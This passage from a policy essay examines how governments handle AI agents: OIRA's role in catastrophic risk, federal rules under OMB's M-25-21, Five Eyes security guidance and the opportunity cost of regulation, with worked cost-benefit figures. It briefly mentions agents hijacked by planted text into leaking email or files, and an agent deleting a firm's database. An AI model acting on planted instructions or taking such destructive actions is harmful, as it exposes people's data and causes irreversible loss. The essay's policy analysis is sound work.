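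This would do little damage if agencies regulated everything they could, because OIRA would only have to block the bad rules. Some economists expect agencies to behave this way because officials want larger budgets and more power. Livermore finds the theory too simple. Officials' pay doesn't rise directly with their agency's budget, and new powers bring controversy that many officials would rather avoid.

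Catastrophic risks are especially easy for governments to neglect. Livermore points out that no agency leads on advanced AI as the EPA does on greenhouse gases, so it is hard to identify who has failed to act. Many of the people a catastrophe would harm can't vote because they live abroad or have not been born. Elections also come too often to reward prevention. If a shared failure of AI agents had a 1% chance of happening each year, a president would have a 96% chance of completing a four-year term without one, and money spent on preventing it would probably look wasted. People also ignore very small probabilities, which adds to the neglect, though they overestimate dangers that films have made vivid.

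The losses from not regulating agents can go unnoticed. In an invented example, 10,000 firms each run agents that cause outsiders $30,000 of harm a year, and a safeguard costing each firm $10,000 a year would halve that harm. Requiring the safeguard would cost $100 million a year and prevent $150 million of harm, for a net gain of $50 million. An agency that proposes the rule must have its economists make a calculation like this one, but if no agency proposes it, nobody has to record the $50 million a year that society forgoes.

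Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review to look for catastrophic risks and compare possible responses, including research funding and new laws. OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Under George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public letters asking for action, including one about labelling trans fats in food. Under Barack Obama, it coordinated a search for outdated rules that identified several hundred changes, with promised savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that these efforts may have drawn staff away from more valuable work, and that OIRA is already overstretched.

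Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. If they are right, the main problem is that governments don't apply the method, which supports Livermore's view that improving it is secondary. For agents, that view seems too optimistic. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts, but there is no long record of failures in models that thousands of firms share. A review of agents would therefore still need a rule for unknown probabilities.

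### What US agencies must assess before using AI

The US government has more direct control over agents in its own offices. The main rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. They cover fully autonomous systems, and therefore agents, but not private firms or national security systems. M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House list, which runs to June 2026, shows no replacement, and that August the government's personnel office, OPM, gave M-25-21 precedence over its own advice in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026).

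The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, health or access to public services. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, using numbers or a qualitative analysis. It also covers direct costs, expected savings, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including the effects of not using AI. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

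Much of this resembles a cost-benefit evaluation. Officials use the existing process as a baseline and have to consider what the public loses if they reject the system. But they don't have to estimate the probability of a disaster or its largest possible cost, put the effects in a common unit, or show that the benefits exceed the costs. OMB has a separate guide to evaluating federal programmes, Circular A-94. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the guide's 1992 text. M-25-21 refers to neither Circular A-94 nor Circular A-4.

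Suppose a federal office ran the agent from the worked example. Its staff could report $600,000 worth of work a year and $50,000 in review costs, and describe the risk of a data leak in a paragraph on privacy. That could satisfy the requirements even though a 0.5% yearly chance of a $100 million disaster makes the agent a net loss. If OMB also required a break-even probability, the official who signs would know that the agent is worth using only if the chance of disaster is below 0.31% a year.

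M-25-21 mentions manipulation, but its example is someone inducing AI to misclassify an input, which fits fooling a fraud detector better than hijacking an agent. OMB's definition of AI risk also excludes the security and confidentiality of the data a model takes in, because other federal policies cover them. The officials who estimate an email agent's benefits may therefore never see an estimate of how often planted text could make it leak private messages.

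Some of the other requirements suit agents well. Agencies must keep monitoring a system after deployment and reassess it after a significant modification, which could include a new model. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum requirements if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and, where possible, people can opt out. This lets agencies release an agent in stages, although even a small pilot can do a lot of harm.

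### Which uses count as high-impact

An agency can avoid the impact assessment if AI is not a principal basis for its decisions. Under OPM's advice on hiring, for example, using AI to summarise applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying records, but the use is high-impact if officials simply approve what the AI recommends. The distinction makes sense, but it depends on officials still reading the records carefully after hundreds of accurate summaries.

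In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggests the easier test of whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would catch more of the dangerous uses but also require assessments for many harmless ones.

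Neither test is ideal for agents, because both are based on what the system is meant to do. An agent that books meeting rooms makes no important decisions, so an agency could reasonably classify it as low-impact. But if the agent can also read staff email, an attacker could use it to steal confidential files. Classifying agents by their permissions would better reflect the expected loss.

Agencies also haven't fully complied with the rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 reported AI uses in 2025, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk-management information. Agencies placed another 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but decided that they did not qualify, according to FedScoop. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet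 the requirements or stop using the systems. Several added details around that time, so less information may now be missing, but some removed the high-impact label instead.

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including bans on particular uses, if the exception is consistent with the law and governmentwide policy. M-25-21 therefore still applies. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Agencies can also waive the minimum requirements of M-25-21, but they have to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

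### The Five Eyes guidance

Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are more cautious. In joint guidance announced on 1 May by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agents only for low-risk tasks. They conclude that, until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for this by "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals).

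Taken literally, this advice would require a firm to accept any loss of efficiency for the slightest improvement in reversibility, so the firm would hardly use agents at all. The advice is more convincing as a rule for cases where nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster. Suppose that delaying an agent's deletions by a day costs a firm $60,000 a year but cuts the loss from a disaster from $100 million to $10 million. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above one in 1,500 a year. To show that the chance is lower, the firm would need about 4,500 independent years without a disaster.

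The security agencies also want a person to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. Their examples, as listed by TechInformed, are system resets, deletions of critical records, and network egress, meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network. Requiring approval for deletions would probably have saved PocketOS's database. Requiring it for all outgoing traffic is less practical, because an agent that reads the internet sends some with every page request. A firm could instead require approval when the agent sends a file or contacts a site for the first time.

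CISA is part of the same government that tells agencies, in M-25-21, to remove unnecessary barriers and adopt AI faster. An agency can follow both CISA's advice and M-25-21 by starting quickly with tasks whose mistakes it can undo. Following both is harder when an agent sends confidential letters or decides who receives benefits in time to pay the rent.

### The opportunity cost of regulation

When governments restrict useful agents, people go without the benefits, a loss that economists call an opportunity cost. CPAC complained that the 2023 version of Circular A-4 downplayed or ignored such costs. OPM applies the same reasoning to the government's own work and warns that agencies may be making hiring slower and worse by not using AI.

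The opportunity cost can change an evaluation's result. Suppose the rule for 10,000 firms also delays each agent by a month, and an agent is worth $60,000 a year to its firm before the cost of the safeguard. The delay costs each firm $5,000, or $50 million in total, which cancels the rule's entire net gain in the first year.

But an estimate of forgone benefits needs the same scrutiny as an estimate of harm. If half of the $60,000 comes from sales that firms expect to take from each other, the delay costs society only $25 million. The delay also prevents $12.5 million of harm that agents would have done to outsiders that month even with the safeguard, so the rule produces a net gain of $37.5 million in its first year. Scrutiny can also raise the estimate. If customers gain another $60,000 a year from each firm's agent, the delay costs them $50 million, and the rule produces a net loss of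 $12.5 million in its first year, followed by gains in later years.

CPAC also criticised the 2023 text for adding methods such as risk-risk trade-offs, which compare the dangers a rule reduces with those it creates, while removing a warning that these methods are speculative. That warning is reasonable, but estimates of the benefits lost when a rule delays agents are equally speculative, since both describe something that did not happen. Firms that sell agents also have a reason to make those benefits look large. The agent in Alibaba's experiment shortened the average customer chat by only 3.2%, so a regulator should ask for similar measurements before accepting a much larger figure. If none exist, it could let some firms start early with limited permissions and measure both the savings and the harm.
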